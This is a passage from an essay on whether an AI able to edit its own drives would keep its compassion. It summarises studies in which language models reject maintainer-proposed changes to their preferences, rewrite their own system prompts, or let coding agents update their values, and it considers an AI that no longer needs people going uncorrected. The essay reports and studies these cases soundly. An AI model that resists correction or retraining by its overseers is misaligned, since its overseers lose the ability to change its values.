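Some drives may also be impossible to remove without removing others. Byrnes suspects that different groups of cells run the friendly and hostile rewards, so a designer could perhaps remove spite and leave sympathy alone. But he thinks sympathy and approval are one circuit that responds to two kinds of situation. If so, the second step in the invented example isn't possible, at least not in that form. A mind that deleted approval would also lose much of its compassion, and that compassion would give it an immediate reason not to make the edit, without any need for foresight. The same entanglement that makes drugs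 so clumsy would then give a caring mind some protection, though a clever enough mind might still rewrite the circuit to separate sympathy from approval.

Reversing an edit should be easier for a mind that can keep a copy of its old self. It could even run an edited copy alongside the original for a month and compare how they treated people, which is a better test than Smith could do with his pill. But the mind has to want to go back, and a mind without compassion may see no reason to restore it. Drugs partly avoid this problem because they wear off whatever the patient has come to think. A careful mind could likewise set every edit to expire after a fixed time unless, with its old drives switched on again, it chose to renew the edit.

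Speed makes this more dangerous. A fast mind might make several edits while it was in the equivalent of Brett's temper. It could also have many second thoughts in a minute. But Brett also needed things to happen, such as an apology from Tiffany or a quiet evening when he missed her, and thinking faster wouldn't make those come sooner.

The people in the human cases also face gatekeepers. A doctor can refuse a prescription, ask who else is in the waiting room, or notice that a patient sounds angry. Programmers would have that role with an AI for as long as they controlled it, though they might be no better at it than some of the Haredi patients' psychiatrists were. Byrnes expects that competition would push developers to replace generous AIs with selfish and ruthless ones, so the developers themselves could be the ones asking to delete compassion.

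In this comparison, I worry most that a very powerful AI might not need other people. A woman who took a drug that removed her compassion would probably lose her friends and perhaps her job, and somebody would tell her why. Other people's reactions correct us even when we have stopped caring about those people, because we still need them for company, money and protection. If an AI without that need made a mistake in editing its social drives, the people it hurt would have no way to make it notice, and it would have to rely on whatever pride or compassion it had left.

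On balance, I expect a mind with strong compassion, good foresight and all its drives in place to keep its compassion in some form. I am much less confident that it would keep its particular attachments or continue to feel compassion for us. Byrnes doesn't yet know how to meet the first condition, strong compassion, because nobody has written a reward function that produces it.

### What current AI models do with their own values

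Nobody can run this experiment on a brain-like AGI, but researchers have begun to study how language models respond to changes in their own values. Much of these models' apparent kindness comes from human text, and Byrnes grants that they behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, although no programmer wrote it in.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated how much various models valued different outcomes, and then how they felt about futures in which their own preferences had flipped. A flip counted as more severe the further apart the model had placed the two outcomes, so that

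Δ(o₁, o₂) = |U(o₁) − U(o₂)|

where U is the value that the model puts on an outcome. Larger models were less willing to accept severe flips. They said so when asked about hypothetical futures, and the paper is careful to add that this doesn't mean they actively resist having their values changed. Still, it fits the idea that more capable minds will tend to protect what they care about.

That protectiveness may depend on what a model takes itself to be. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. Some versions learned that they were their preferences, and others that they were their goal, their stored parameters, the process currently running, or their whole family of models. The researchers filtered out dialogues that expressed a wish or a value. They then told the model that a maintainer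 proposed to replace one of these things and asked whether it approved.

Versions that identified with their preferences rejected new preferences 24 percentage points more often than the untrained models did, while the rise was only 8 points for those that identified with their goal. Most versions also became more willing to give up the things they didn't identify with. This resembles the surveys in which people refused pills for kindness, a trait they thought fundamental to who they were. It suggests that a mind might defend its compassion partly because it thinks of itself as compassionate, and that someone could weaken this defence just by teaching it to see itself differently.

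The choices were hypothetical, though, and a maintainer was proposing the change. A model that refuses to let someone else replace its preferences might still rewrite them itself. Many people also resist changes imposed by others while willingly making their own.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models from 2024 and 2025 the tools to rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted the draft or declared itself finished. In some runs Stroganov told the model to improve itself, in others to make itself happier, and in others he gave it no goal. There were 54 runs, three for each combination of model and instruction.

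Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models and stayed there, even in a run that Stroganov extended to 101 rounds. When a model stopped depended more on which model it was than on his instructions. The two Claude models declared themselves finished in all 18 of their runs, while GPT-4o did so in one of nine.

The models didn't gradually edit their stated values away, which is mildly reassuring. But Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior, and the models' training stayed the same throughout. A model that already leans towards honesty will probably write "be honest" whenever it is given a blank prompt. This is more like a person rewriting his New Year's resolutions a hundred times than like a person taking a drug. A mind could also keep its honesty, clarity and curiosity while having no compassion for us.

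Another experiment found less stability. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), researchers gave coding agents different written values, such as openness or conservation, and compared their scores on a programming benchmark. When the agents could also update their values in every round, the gap between the best and worst scores shrank to about a third. Agents that began with openness did worse than before, and those that began with conservation did better. The starting values evidently mattered less once the agents could change them. However, the experiment measured performance, and two agents with quite different values can get the same score.

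None of this closely resembles the invented vote. A better experiment would train several separate motives into a model, let it remove them one at a time, and start different copies with different deletions. If the copies all ended up with the same motives, I would worry less about the order in which a mind edits its motives.
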